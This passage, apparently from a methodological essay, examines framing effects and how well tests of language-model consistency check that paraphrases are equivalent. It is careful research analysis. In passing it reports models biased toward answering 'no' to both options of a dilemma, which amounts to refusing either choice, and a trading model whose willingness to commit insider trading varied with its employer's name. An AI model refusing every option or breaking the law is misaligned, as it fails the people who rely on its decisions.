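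Speakers also reveal their opinions in this way. Sher and McKenzie had participants read about a research team that was either brilliant or hopeless. Both teams had the same rate of successful projects, but the brilliant team took on very hard projects, and its successes were revolutionary. Participants were much more likely to report the brilliant team's record as a *success* rate than the hopeless team's. In an earlier study by other researchers, people had judged a team more favorably after reading its success rate than after reading the equivalent failure rate. If speakers use "success rate" as a mild recommendation, those people had some reason to judge the team more favorably when they read it.

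### How much one word can tell a patient

A medical example shows how the inference works. A doctor tells a patient that a treatment has an 80% survival rate after five years, when she could have said that it has a 20% mortality rate. The patient doesn't know what is usual for his disease, and thinks it equally likely that this treatment's results are above or below average. Suppose that doctors mention the survival rate 70% of the time when results are above average and 40% of the time when they are below (these percentages are invented). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the treatment is above average, given that the doctor said "survival rate", is:

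(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.55 ≈ 64%

If she mentions the mortality rate instead, it is:

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.15 / 0.45 ≈ 33%

The patient hears the same statistic either way, but his estimate differs by about 30 points depending on the wording. The difference matters to him because an above-average treatment is probably better than the alternatives, so he has more reason to accept it. A patient would learn nothing from the doctor's wording about whether 80% is above average if he already knew that 70% of people survive with the usual treatment, or if the doctor used both phrases equally often whatever the results.

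People may also prefer the positive description because of a bias. The usual example is ground beef, which people rate more highly when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". Leong (2017) describes two explanations of this kind. In one, "lean" has more pleasant associations. In the other, "lean" makes people think of favorable evidence first, so they retrieve more of it overall. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative, in which "75% lean" implies that ground beef is usually less lean than this, and shoppers reasonably take that into account. The experiments with dice and cups show that wording can carry this kind of information and that people can use it, but not that this explains all, or even most, of the effect on ratings.

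Sher and McKenzie say "we do not know" whether important information leaks from the two wordings of the disease problem itself. In a preliminary experiment, participants read complete descriptions of both programs, said which they preferred, and then described the programs to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the certain program, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If a committee member initially thought the two preferences equally likely, hearing "saved" would raise the probability that the speaker favored the certain program to about 63%, and hearing "die" would lower it to about 27%.

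But most participants described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, which the original problem never does. It is also unclear why the speaker's preference should matter much. Respondents are told that the figures are exact scientific estimates, so they can infer little about what will happen from the speaker's taste for risk. Information leakage may explain part of the drop from 72% to 22%, but the case is much weaker than it is for survival rates.

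### Agamemnon and rational framing

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further in *Frame It Again* (2020), arguing that someone can rationally value one outcome differently under two descriptions even if she knows they describe the same thing and has learned nothing from a speaker. One of his main examples is Agamemnon, the Greek king who must sacrifice his daughter before the goddess Artemis will let his fleet sail to Troy. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will is the same act as murdering his daughter. Bermúdez thinks these preferences can be rational because each description brings out a real reason, and no neutral description captures both.

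The obvious reply is that Agamemnon has two good reasons and hasn't finished weighing them. Once he considers both, he should form one overall preference or admit that he can't decide. A critic can also say that Agamemnon is judging two features of the act rather than ranking the act twice. He approves of its obedience and is horrified by its cruelty, and there is nothing odd about that. Bermúdez would presumably answer that some conflicts never resolve into a single ranking, which seems true of characters in tragedies and perhaps of some real people.

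This defence is harder to use for a language model in a consistency test. Agamemnon holds both descriptions in mind at once, while the model sees one wording per conversation. If that wording leaves out the daughter, the model lacks a fact, and its answer should differ for that reason alone. If both wordings include all the facts, the model could weigh obedience against murder under either of them, and a verdict that changes with the wording suggests that it didn't. A free-text reply could show that it had weighed them, by naming both reasons and explaining why neither settles the matter, but a forced "yes" or "no" could not.

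### Models that prefer inaction, and models that prefer "no"

Comparing models with people can help to show whether a shift has a good explanation, because people are good at picking up hints. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave models and people realistic moral dilemmas that set costs and benefits against moral rules. The models had a stronger omission bias than the people, meaning that they more often favored doing nothing over acting. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so their decision or advice changed with how the question was worded. The people had no such bias. A comparison of models with and without chatbot fine-tuning suggested that the fine-tuning was the likely source of both biases.

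The preference for inaction is defensible. A model that condemns causing a harm but accepts allowing it may have a stable view, as may a person who distinguishes killing from letting die, even if the researchers call the preference a bias.

The preference for "no" has no comparable defence. In an invented example, a hospital director must either stop a drug trial or let it continue. A model that answers "no" to "Do you stop the trial?" and "no" to "Do you let the trial continue?" has refused both of the only two options. Information leakage doesn't help here either. Someone who asks about stopping the trial may be hinting that there is a case for stopping it, but that would be a reason to say "yes" more often. And if the wording did carry a hint in favor of "no", one would expect people to respond to it too. (A test can tell the two preferences apart by varying the action and the wording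 separately.)

### The argument from pragmatics

Pragmatics is the study of what people convey in context beyond the literal meaning of their words. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain why models might reasonably respond differently to paraphrases. The study covers models that grade other models' output and does not address values. Five models graded dialogues, answers and summaries, each with five versions of the grading instructions. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.89 when identical instructions were repeated, but fell to between 0.24 and 0.40 across the paraphrases, depending on which of the paper's averages is used. Human graders given the same paraphrases scored 0.80.

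In an appendix, Subasic and colleagues set out two views of what should happen. If a grader responds only to truth conditions, two instructions with the same truth conditions should produce the same grades. But a grader that has learned language from conversation will also respond to implicatures, to how prominent a piece of information is, and to register. Their example is a pair of questions about a chatbot's reply:

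- "Is the response understandable?"
- "Is the response … clear and easy to comprehend?"

They suggest that the extra words in the second question imply that the reply's clarity is not obvious, and so raise the standard it has to meet. They call this kind of sensitivity adaptive in ordinary language use, even though it makes the grades less stable.

The two questions in the example differ in propositional content, although Subasic and colleagues say they don't. Instructions for a tax return may be understandable after an hour's work without being easy to comprehend. A careful grader should therefore sometimes answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, even without any implicature. Human annotators rated the paraphrases as highly equivalent (76 out of 100 on average), which is fair for the task as a whole but doesn't rule out a difference like this one.

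If the pragmatic explanation is right and "clear and easy" raises the standard, graders should say "yes" less often to that version. Agreement scores can't confirm this, because they fall whether graders say "yes" more often or less. Subasic and colleagues looked for features of the instructions, such as role, layout and formality, that consistently made different models agree more, and found none. In the main text, they interpret the instability as a response to superficial differences that nobody can predict. This is hard to reconcile with the appendix, because listeners can use a hint only if it is fairly predictable.

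The human graders are probably the best evidence. They understand hints at least as well as a model does, yet the paraphrases changed their grades much less, so most of the drop in the models' agreement is unlikely to be a sensible response to what the instructions implied. Subasic and colleagues also found that agreement fell less on factual tasks than on matters of taste, and suggest that ambiguity leaves more room for pragmatic inference. Ambiguity also leaves more borderline cases, where any small disturbance could change the grade.

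### When nobody chose the words

Information leakage depends on a speaker whose beliefs affect her words, and a consistency test may have no such speaker. A tester, or a model she uses, has produced several wordings because the test needs them, so the choice of "mortality rate" in the fourth one is not evidence about any treatment. One might conclude that the model being tested shouldn't infer anything from it.

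But the model usually can't know this. A test prompt often looks like a message from a user, and a user who writes "mortality rate" may well have a reason for choosing those words. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* points out that people who violate a norm of rationality in an artificial experiment won't necessarily do badly in their normal environment. Likewise, a model that infers something from the wording of a test prompt may be wrong about that prompt and still be doing what serves its real users best.

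Sensible listeners also consider what the speaker wants. Leong (2018) points out that leakage applies to cooperative settings, and asks whether people adjust when the speaker's interests conflict with theirs. A surgeon who profits from an operation may quote its survival rate regardless of how it compares with the average, so a sensible patient would discount her choice of words. A model that recognized a test or a sales pitch would have a similar reason to discount the wording.

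For many questions about values, it's also hard to see what the wording could reveal. The doctor knows something her patient doesn't. Similarly, someone who describes a quarrel with her sister knows more about it than the model does, so her choice between "argued" and "screamed" is evidence about what happened. But someone who asks "Is it wrong to lie to a friend to spare her feelings?" has no private facts about the morality of lying. Her wording may reveal her own opinion, which is weak evidence at best about the right answer. So a change in a model's verdict is easier to justify for a described case than for a general principle.

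### How large a shift the information can justify

Even when a wording leaks relevant information, the answer may change far more than that information justifies. Sher and McKenzie claim only that leakage justifies the direction of the usual effects, and their argument doesn't establish how large those effects should be.

The medical example can supply one. Suppose a model would put the probability that the patient should accept the treatment at 80% if it knew that the results were above average, and at 30% if it knew that they were below. When the doctor says "survival rate", the model should be about 64% confident that they are above average, so its estimate should be:

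0.64 × 80% + 0.36 × 30% ≈ 62%

When the doctor says "mortality rate", the same calculation gives about 47%. Her choice of words therefore justifies a difference of about 15 points. If the model's estimates were 75% and 35%, it would be reacting in the right direction but much too strongly. No wording could justify a difference of more than 50 points in this example, even if doctors revealed the average perfectly.

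This check only works for graded answers. Suppose the model must answer "accept" or "refuse" and accepts whenever its estimate is above 50%. It will then accept every time at 62% and refuse every time at 47%. A weak hint can completely flip a rational respondent's answer near the borderline, so a large change in the share of "accept" answers doesn't by itself show an overreaction.

### Tokens that happen to carry information

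A model might also shift by the right amount for the wrong reason. It may have learned that "mortality" often appears near bad news, and so give gloomier answers whenever the word appears. This resembles the account of human framing in which "lean" just has pleasant associations.

The distinction is not entirely clear for a model, because a model learns its associations from what people write. If doctors mention mortality more often when results are poor, then a model that associates "mortality" with poor results is using real information. It may not matter much whether anything in the model resembles reasoning about a speaker.

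The distinction between a word's associations and the information it provides starts to matter when the two differ. If the prompt states the average survival rate, the word "mortality" is no longer evidence of how the treatment compares with that average, so a model that remains pessimistic is responding to the word's associations. The trading model that broke the law less often when its employer had a different name is a clearer example, because the name plainly gave no information about insider trading. A model can also make both kinds of change, so one justified change doesn't show that its other answers are justified.

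### Training a model to give the same answer

These distinctions matter in practice if developers train models to be consistent as well as testing whether they are. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld has been studying whether such training could make models better at philosophy. Nobody knows whether insects are conscious, for example, so trainers can't reward a model for getting the answer right. But people often agree that two questions should receive the same answer, and a computer can check whether the model's answers match. Oesterheld hopes that a model trained this way would also learn to think such questions through more carefully.

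His preliminary results give this hope modest support. He took a collection of critiques that models rate for quality and had models write 398 slightly reworded versions, each of which he approved by hand. Across 32 models, those that rated worse also tended to rate less consistently. The correlation was 0.19, or 0.38 without one extreme outlier. He also varied the prompt and temperature for a single model, which is closer to what training would do. This gave a correlation of 0.24 for GPT-5 Nano and 0.03 for the older Haiku 3. At a correlation of 0.24, consistency accounts for about 6% of the variance in rating ability.

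Oesterheld divides his measure of inconsistency by how much the model's ratings vary overall, so that a model cannot score well by giving everything the same rating. He notes that a model could still improve its score by giving more extreme ratings, such as 0 and 1, without judging any better.

Approving every pair by hand doesn't scale, and Oesterheld expects that models could generate and check paraphrases automatically. If some of those pairs differ in meaning, they will not only make test scores misleading, but also lead training that rewards consistency to push the model to ignore the difference.

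In the earlier example of "lie" and "deceive", suppose the right level of confidence that the act is permissible is 80% for lying and 55% for deceiving. A model rewarded only for agreement gets the highest reward whenever its two answers are the same. It could answer 67.5% to both, which is wrong in both cases, or 10% to both, which is even further from the right answers.

A reward for accuracy would pull the answers apart again. Let a and b be the right answers and x and y the model's, and suppose that training minimizes:

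(x − a)² + (y − b)² + λ(x − y)²

Here λ is the weight that the trainer gives to agreement. The model scores best when the gap between its answers is (a − b) / (1 + 2λ). With λ = 1, the correct gap of 25 points shrinks to about 8. The gap stays at 25 only when λ = 0, which means the trainer doesn't reward agreement at all. The questions Oesterheld cares about also have no reliable measure of accuracy, which was the reason for turning to consistency.

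The harm would extend beyond near-synonyms. Rewarding a model for giving the same verdict on both versions of the dispute about the cup of tea would teach it to ignore whether the boyfriend had already dismissed his girlfriend's complaint. A model trained on many pairs like this might become worse at taking in what people tell it, or it might learn to say "it depends" to everything.

Rewarding agreement only between equivalent wordings would avoid these problems, but someone has to identify which wordings are equivalent. Oesterheld mentions another kind of constraint that may be easier to satisfy. A claim can't be less probable than the same claim with something added to it. So a model should be at least as confident that a government may tax inheritances as it is that a government may tax both inheritances and gifts. A reward based on this rule would penalize a model for being more confident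 in the longer claim, but would still allow it to give different answers about the two claims.

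## How people and models check that paraphrases are equivalent

Reading every pair of wordings is slow, so researchers mostly let software decide which paraphrases to keep and have people judge a sample. They then report a single figure, such as 95% agreement, as evidence that the wordings in a test mean the same thing. The meaning of that figure depends on the question the judges answered.

### What human judges have to decide

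Moore and colleagues showed annotators all the wordings of one opinion question and asked, "Are all these questions asking the same thing?" In *Same Question, Different Answers*, a study of factual and mathematical questions, a University of Maryland team asked annotators whether two wordings "ask the exact same thing", so that either could replace the other without changing the answer. Subasic and colleagues asked whether two sets of grading instructions required the same evaluation task. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked whether an edit to a test question had changed or removed anything crucial, so that the original correct answer no longer reliably followed.

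| Study | What the judge sees | What a pass means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | A whole set of wordings, usually five | All of them ask the same thing | 69% of judgments |
| *Same Question, Different Answers* | Two wordings | They are interchangeable | 92% to 98%, depending on the benchmark |
| Subasic and colleagues | Two sets of instructions | They set the same task | Average score of 76 out of 100 |
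| Romanou and colleagues | A question before and after an edit | The correct answer still follows | 99.8%, with GPT-5 as the judge |

The 99.8% comes from the easiest of these questions, which is whether an edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. Romanou and colleagues tested typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 judged 2,400 edited questions and found five failures, all caused by damage to critical words, such as breaking up "greater than". Three experts judged a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time. The result is believable because a misspelled chemistry question nearly always keeps its answer. But this standard needs an answer key, which moral questions don't have, and whether rewording a moral question changes its right answer is what's in dispute.

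*Brittlebench* also contains true paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote. Three experts rated their quality from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. Romanou and colleagues added some deliberately poor paraphrases (about 5% of the sample) to anchor the low end of the scale. The experts agreed well, but some of that agreement must come from the deliberately poor items. The agreement also doesn't show that the experts could spot when a paraphrase had changed "must" to "should".

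The average of 76 out of 100 is hard to interpret. Every pair of instructions might be slightly off, or about a quarter might be badly off and the rest perfect, and these possibilities would affect a consistency test very differently. The reviewers who approved 100 rewritten Reddit dilemmas had to answer a vaguer question, whether the core conflict survived.

### The ValueConsistency study

By 2024, several research groups had given opinion surveys to language models and reported what values the models held. Moore and colleagues pointed out that this assumes a model has consistent values, and built a dataset called ValueConsistency to test the assumption.

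GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the dataset. It listed controversial topics (such as euthanasia) and uncontroversial ones (such as Thanksgiving) for the United States, China, Germany and Japan. For each topic it wrote several questions, usually answerable with "yes" or "no", and marked which answer supports the topic. It then paraphrased the questions and translated some of them. The dataset has about 8,000 questions, or 3,793 without the translations. The paraphrasing instructions required that anyone who answered "yes" to the original should also answer "yes" to the rewording.

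The researchers read all the English paraphrases themselves. They removed three of the 657 on controversial topics, including the pair that turned "should" into "the government's responsibility", and none of the 396 on uncontroversial topics. For the Chinese, German and Japanese sets, they recruited people fluent in both English and the language of the set. These annotators said that all the questions meant the same thing in 389 of 562 judgments (69%). The rate ranged from about 65% for Japanese to about 74% for German.

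Moore and colleagues report that 69% is significantly better than chance, which they set at 50%. That rules out random guessing by the annotators, but it doesn't show how many of the wordings differ in meaning, which a tester needs to know. If the annotators were right, 31% of the sets contained at least one wording that differed in meaning. In a set of five wordings, with four compared to the first, that rate would result if each of the four independently had about a 9% chance of differing (1 − 0.91⁴ ≈ 0.31).

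Some of the "no" answers may have been careless, so 9% could be too high, but it is still far above the 0.5% that the researchers removed in English. GPT-4 may paraphrase better in English. The researchers also checked their own dataset in English, whereas outsiders checked the other languages. Without outside judgments of the English sets, we can't tell how much each of these contributes to the gap.

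A few of the English sets that passed the review look doubtful. One contains both "Can censorship be justified when used by governments for national security purposes?" and "Should governments be allowed to employ censorship for the sake of national security?" Someone might answer "yes" to the first because she thinks censoring troop movements in wartime is justified, and "no" to the second because she wants a law against censorship, since most governments would abuse the power. Censorship was among the topics on which answers varied most across paraphrases.

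However, similar differences appear in sets where answers hardly varied. "Can businesses refuse service to LGBTQ+ individuals on the grounds of religious beliefs?" could be a question about current law, while "Should businesses have the right to refuse" plainly is not, yet answers on this topic were among the most consistent. A difference in meaning doesn't always change the answer, so we can't assume that the drift in meaning in the censorship set caused the variation there.

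The models tested, all now old, were Llama 2, Llama 3, Command R, Yi, a Japanese model from Stability AI, and GPT-4o. The researchers mostly used the probability that a model gave to each answer option, which avoids sampling noise. They compared the distributions of answers with a variant of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. On their scale, 0 is perfect consistency, and about 0.46 is the maximum inconsistency when there are two options.

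For comparison, 81 Americans answered all the paraphrases of a question, and another 84 answered different questions about one topic. The large models were at least as consistent as these people on both tests. Models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were generally more consistent than versions fine-tuned as assistants, though Llama 3 was an exception on paraphrases. Most models were somewhat less consistent in free text than in multiple choice.

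The comparison makes the models look slightly more consistent relative to people than they are, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge. People could only answer "yes" or "no", so a person whose confidence in "yes" fell from 55% to 45% would be recorded as reversing completely, while the same shift in a model would be recorded as a small change. The gap between people and models shrank when the researchers used a measure that ignores how confident each answer is.

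The comparison is unusually fair in one respect. The people and the models answered the same wordings, so any paraphrase that changed the question changed it for both.

### Judging two wordings or answering them

People may judge two questions equivalent and still answer them differently. Subasic and colleagues cite an earlier study in which paraphrasing annotators' guidelines lowered their agreement from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators confirmed that the task was the same.

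Judges are good at catching differences they can name, such as a changed modal verb, an extra condition or a false presupposition. They can catch these even when the difference doesn't matter given their own views. For example, someone who is sure that the government spies on its citizens can still notice that only one of two questions presupposes that it does.

Differences in connotation are harder for judges to catch. A judge who had never seen the survey results could easily accept "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" as two names for the same spending. Judges may also miss a change in the asker's apparent purpose, because wordings read as items on a list in a labelling task don't look like messages from someone in trouble.

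People who answer the questions can be influenced by a connotation without noticing it, so their answers can reveal drift that no judge would report. But this works only when the drift is enough to change someone's answer. A respondent who opposes all censorship will say "no" to every wording in the censorship set, so her consistency isn't evidence that the wordings are equivalent. A changed answer also doesn't show whether the person had a reason for it or just lost concentration.

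Respondents who see all the wordings in a row also notice that they are answering the same question again, and most people don't like to contradict themselves. Participants in the ValueConsistency study typically finished in two and a half minutes, so they almost certainly remembered their earlier answers. Subasic and colleagues had ten people grade 650 items under the paraphrased instructions and, to limit this problem, never had anyone grade the same item under two versions back to back. A split ballot, in which each person sees only one wording, avoids the problem but needs far more people.

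### Embedding similarity

The cheapest automatic check uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Texts with similar content should get vectors that point in similar directions. For vectors *a* and *b*, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine similarity between the original's vector and the paraphrase's vector is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The tester picks a threshold and discards any paraphrase that scores below it.

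A toy model shows why a paraphrase can get a high similarity score despite an important change. Suppose each word has its own vector of length 1, the vectors of different words are at right angles, and a text's vector is the sum of its word vectors. If we replace one word in a text of *n* different words with a new word, the similarity to the original is (*n* − 1)/*n*. That is 0.90 for a ten-word question and 0.98 for a 50-word dilemma, whether the new word is a harmless synonym or changes "lie" to "deceive". Real embedding models are much better and take synonyms and word order into account, but they still summarize the whole text in one vector, so changing one decisive word can have little effect on the score when the rest of the text stays the same.

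In the study by Xie and colleagues, for example, hedging an instruction moved its vector much less than adding typos did, although the hedge changed the meaning more.

The five versions of each grading instruction used by Subasic and colleagues had an average similarity of 0.93, well above the 0.80 threshold they describe as common. The versions shared few words, as paraphrases should. But more similar pairs did not produce more consistent grades. The correlation was −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

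They conclude that the models were reacting to features other than meaning. Another explanation is that the embedding model doesn't capture the differences in meaning that affected the grades, such as the one between "understandable" and "clear and easy to comprehend". The similarities also fell in a narrow range, roughly 0.92 to 0.95, which makes any correlation hard to detect.

### Entailment in both directions

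A second check uses a classifier trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The tester runs it on the original and the paraphrase in both orders, and keeps the paraphrase only if both entailment probabilities are high.

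Entailment has to be checked in both directions. "I must report the theft" entails "I may report the theft", since nobody has a duty to do what is forbidden. A check in that direction alone would accept the change from "must" to "may". The reverse check should reject it, because permission to report a theft doesn't create a duty to report it.

A classifier's score is hard to interpret when both texts are questions, so a tester can first turn each question into the statement that a "yes" would make. But then the check misses some presuppositions. Take the two earlier questions about spying:

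| Answer | "Does the government spy on its citizens, and is that wrong?" | "Is it wrong that the government spies on its citizens?" | Does each entail the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It spies, and that is wrong | It is wrong that it spies | Yes |
| No | It doesn't spy, or spying isn't wrong | It isn't wrong that it spies | No |

The "yes" statements pass in both directions, but the "no" statements fail, because only the second presupposes the spying. So a tester who also ran the check on the "no" statements would catch some changes of presupposition, if the classifier can detect them.

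Even a perfect entailment classifier would not make this check reliable for connotation. "The dog howled" and "the cur howled" entail each other, at least on Frege's view, so the classifier would pass them as equivalent.

### A model as judge

The third check is to ask a language model whether two wordings mean the same. This is the most flexible of the three, because the tester can tell the model what to look for. *Same Question, Different Answers* has the model judge whether the candidate paraphrase has the same intent and meaning as the original. The model also answers several other questions, including whether the two imply the same thing, carry the same assumptions and can be answered the same way. In principle, these questions cover presupposition and implicature.

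However, the model must reply with a single YES or NO, and a YES doesn't show whether it checked the assumptions or only the topic. Asking about each property separately would be more informative but more expensive.

Using the same model to write and judge the paraphrases adds a further risk. If a model treats "should" and "has a responsibility to" as interchangeable when it writes, it may well do so again when it judges. In *Brittlebench*, GPT-4o both wrote the paraphrases and graded them. Its grade matched the rounded average of the human ratings for 83% of the paraphrases, but the rank correlation between its grades and theirs was only 0.45. In other words, GPT-4o agreed that most of its paraphrases were good and was much less reliable about which were better. (With nearly every rating at 4 or 5, there was little to rank.)

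### A pipeline that combines the checks

*Same Question, Different Answers* describes one of the more careful procedures. The Maryland team took questions from four benchmarks: SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, which test factual knowledge, and GSM8K and MATH-500, which test mathematics. Each question went through these steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini writes several paraphrases. Each prompt includes either a structural tip, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as "casual" or "confident".
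2. A filter counts the words that the paraphrase shares with the original and divides by the length of the shorter text. Only paraphrases below 0.8 stay in, which removes near copies.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the paraphrase means the same as the original.
4. An entailment classifier checks the pair in both directions, and each score must reach 0.75.

Five annotators then judged about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the pipeline on 98.0% of the pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K. Overall, they disagreed with it on about 58 pairs, or about 4.6%.

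GPT-4.1-mini both wrote the paraphrases and served as the first judge, so the team also tried adding a second judge and keeping only the paraphrases that both judges accepted. On GSM8K this raised agreement with the annotators from 92.4% to about 97.7%. The second judge evidently caught many non-equivalent pairs that the first judge and the entailment check had let through.

The two models they tried as second judge rejected very different shares of the paraphrases. Before the extra check, a GSM8K question had 8.44 paraphrases on average. GPT-5 rejected roughly 14% of them, leaving 7.30, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini rejected nearly half, leaving 4.37. Annotators had objected to less than 8%, so at least one of these judges, and probably both, rejected many paraphrases that people would have accepted. That may change which kinds of wording remain in the test.

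The pipeline suits questions that have a correct answer. A "confident" or "supportive" version of an arithmetic problem has the same solution as a neutral one. But the same instruction could turn "Is it wrong to read a partner's messages?" into "Surely it's wrong to read a partner's messages?", which invites agreement. Although the judge's prompt forbids changes of sentiment, the human check included no moral questions, so it didn't test how well the judge would enforce this on them.

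*Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same team, uses GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini as judges, so GPT-4.1-mini no longer checks its own paraphrases. The paper reports that human annotators agreed with the pipeline on 96.9% to 98.0% of 1,072 pairs from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. The earlier study had 460, 232 and 380 pairs from those benchmarks, which also total 1,072, and its agreement rates for SimpleQA and TruthfulQA were also 96.9% and 98.0%.

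This makes it very likely that the later paper reuses the earlier annotations. If so, the two papers amount to one human check. None of the 1,072 pairs come from the later paper's three other benchmarks, which include MATH-500.

### Would these checks catch a changed presupposition or connotation?

The human checks in both Maryland papers measure whether people agree with the pipeline's verdicts on factual and mathematical paraphrases. These paraphrases probably contain few changes of connotation that matter. A direct test would include pairs with a known difference in meaning and count how many the tools reject. The planted paraphrases in *Brittlebench* don't provide this test, since they were meant to be poor overall and to calibrate the human raters.

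Instead, we have a few cases where the checks missed a difference. Human reviewers accepted the change from "understandable" to "clear and easy to comprehend", the embedding similarity was high, and three language models gave similarity ratings of around 80%. The two censorship questions got past both the instructions given to GPT-4 and a review by the researchers. In both cases, the two wordings literally ask different things, which should be easier to spot than a difference in connotation.

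A small test would be easy to run. Survey research has already supplied pairs whose differences are well documented, such as "the rising crime rate" and "law enforcement", or "forbid" and "not allow". A tester could mix these with harmless pairs and see what her pipeline does. If it accepted "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" as equivalent, she would know not to rely on it for political questions. (A model may recognize such famous examples, so less familiar pairs would give a better estimate.)

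### How a few bad pairs can supply many of the flips

Suppose a tester has 100 pairs of wordings, and a model changes its answer on 12 of them. Annotators approve 94 of the pairs, which is about as good as the pipelines above. The other six differ in meaning. If the model changes its answer on 80% of those six, they account for:

6 × 0.8 = 4.8 flips

The 6 non-equivalent pairs out of 100 produced 4.8 of the 12 flips, or 40%. The other 94 pairs produced 7.2 flips, so the flip rate for equivalent pairs is 7.7%, not 12%.

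In general, if *c* is the share of non-equivalent pairs, *d* is how often the model flips on them and *F* is the overall flip rate, then non-equivalent pairs supply *cd*/*F* of the flips. The same six pairs matter more when the model flips less:

| Flips in 100 pairs | Flips from the six bad pairs | Share of all flips | Flip rate for the other 94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.8 | 16% | 26.8% |
| 12 | 4.8 | 40% | 7.7% |
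| 6 | 4.8 | 80% | 1.3% |

Whether an agreement rate of 94% is high enough therefore depends on the model's flip rate. If a model flips on 30% of pairs, most of the flips must have causes other than non-equivalent paraphrases. If it flips on only 6%, non-equivalent pairs could cause nearly all of them. Testing more consistent models requires paraphrase sets with fewer non-equivalent pairs, and a set that was good enough to reveal inconsistency in the models of 2023 may have too many to measure it in current ones.

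The assumed 80% may be too high, because a model can give the same answer to two questions that differ, as the questions about refusing service show. If the model flipped on only 20% of the bad pairs, those pairs would account for 1.2 of the 12 flips, or 10%. Testers can avoid relying on an assumed rate by reporting the flip rate separately for the pairs that annotators accepted and the pairs they rejected.

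Noise also causes some of the flips. With a noise floor of 4%, the 94 good pairs would produce about 3.8 flips even if the wording had no effect. Subtracting those and the 4.8 flips from the bad pairs leaves 3.4 of the original 12 that the tester can attribute to wording.

Sample size also limits what a human check can detect. If annotators approve every pair in a random sample of 100, up to about 3% of all pairs could still be bad (at the usual 95% confidence level). Annotators can also miss differences in meaning in the pairs they check.

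The stricter filters on GSM8K give this arithmetic a partial test. *Same Question, Different Answers* reports how often the original answer differs from the majority answer (the mismatch rate). If bad pairs add a similar number of mismatches for every model, then removing them should make a large relative difference to consistent models and hardly any to inconsistent ones. That is roughly what happened:

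| Model | Mismatch rate with one judge | With GPT-5 as second judge | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 1.35% | −49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 1.98% | −36% |
| GPT-4o | 2.88% | 2.08% | −28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.70% | 12.77% | +1% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.34% | 22.53% | +1% |

The median change across all 15 models was a drop of about 0.6 percentage points. The paper concludes that loose paraphrases don't explain the instability it found. This seems right for the weaker models, but about half of the measured mismatch for GPT-4.1-mini disappeared once a second model had checked the paraphrases.

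A rate of 2.66% is only about 26 questions. The stricter filter also left fewer paraphrases per question, and it may have removed some that were equivalent but awkward. So removing bad pairs probably explains some of the drop, but perhaps not all of it.

The problem is worse when a test counts a set as inconsistent if it contains any disagreement. If 7.6% of the GSM8K paraphrases are bad, and bad ones occur independently, a question with 8.44 paraphrases has about a 49% chance of having at least one bad one (1 − 0.924^8.44). GPT-4.1-mini gave conflicting results on 15.9% of the GSM8K sets. Bad paraphrases could in principle account for all of those conflicts, although nothing shows that they do.

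The same reasoning can also support a finding of instability. Faghih and colleagues had Qwen-3 8B answer TruthfulQA questions repeatedly. Two answers to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, and two answers to different wordings differed 17.2% of the time. Annotators had rejected 2% of the TruthfulQA paraphrases. Either paraphrase in a pair could be faulty, so up to about 4% of the comparisons might involve a difference in meaning. Even if the answers differed in correctness in all of those comparisons, that would explain only about 4 of the 10.6 percentage points between the two rates.

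In tests of values, paraphrases that differ in meaning usually make models change their answers more often, so they cast more doubt on a finding that models are inconsistent than on a finding that they are consistent. The paraphrases in the ValueConsistency study probably made its models look less consistent than they were, which doesn't undermine its conclusion that large models are about as consistent as people. Bonagiri and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from 50,000 machine-written paraphrases that nobody had fully checked, so their conclusion is much less secure.

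## What is lost when wordings are controlled too tightly

If a few paraphrase pairs that differ in meaning can cause most of a consistent model's flips, the obvious remedy is to filter pairs more strictly. Without tight control, nobody can safely attribute any flip to incoherence.

A filter that rejects every pair of wordings whose meanings might differ leaves a set of very similar wordings. A model's answers to those may be a poor guide to how it answers its users.

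### Paraphrases that barely rephrase

The wordings in this invented set are about as equivalent as wordings can be:

- "Is it wrong to read a partner's private messages?"
- "Is reading a partner's private messages wrong?"
- "is it wrogn to read a partners private messages"

A model that answers "yes" to all three wordings can handle typos and changes in word order. But someone with this problem is more likely to write that her boyfriend's phone kept buzzing, that she looked, and that she now feels awful. We can infer very little from the three answers about how the model would reply to her.

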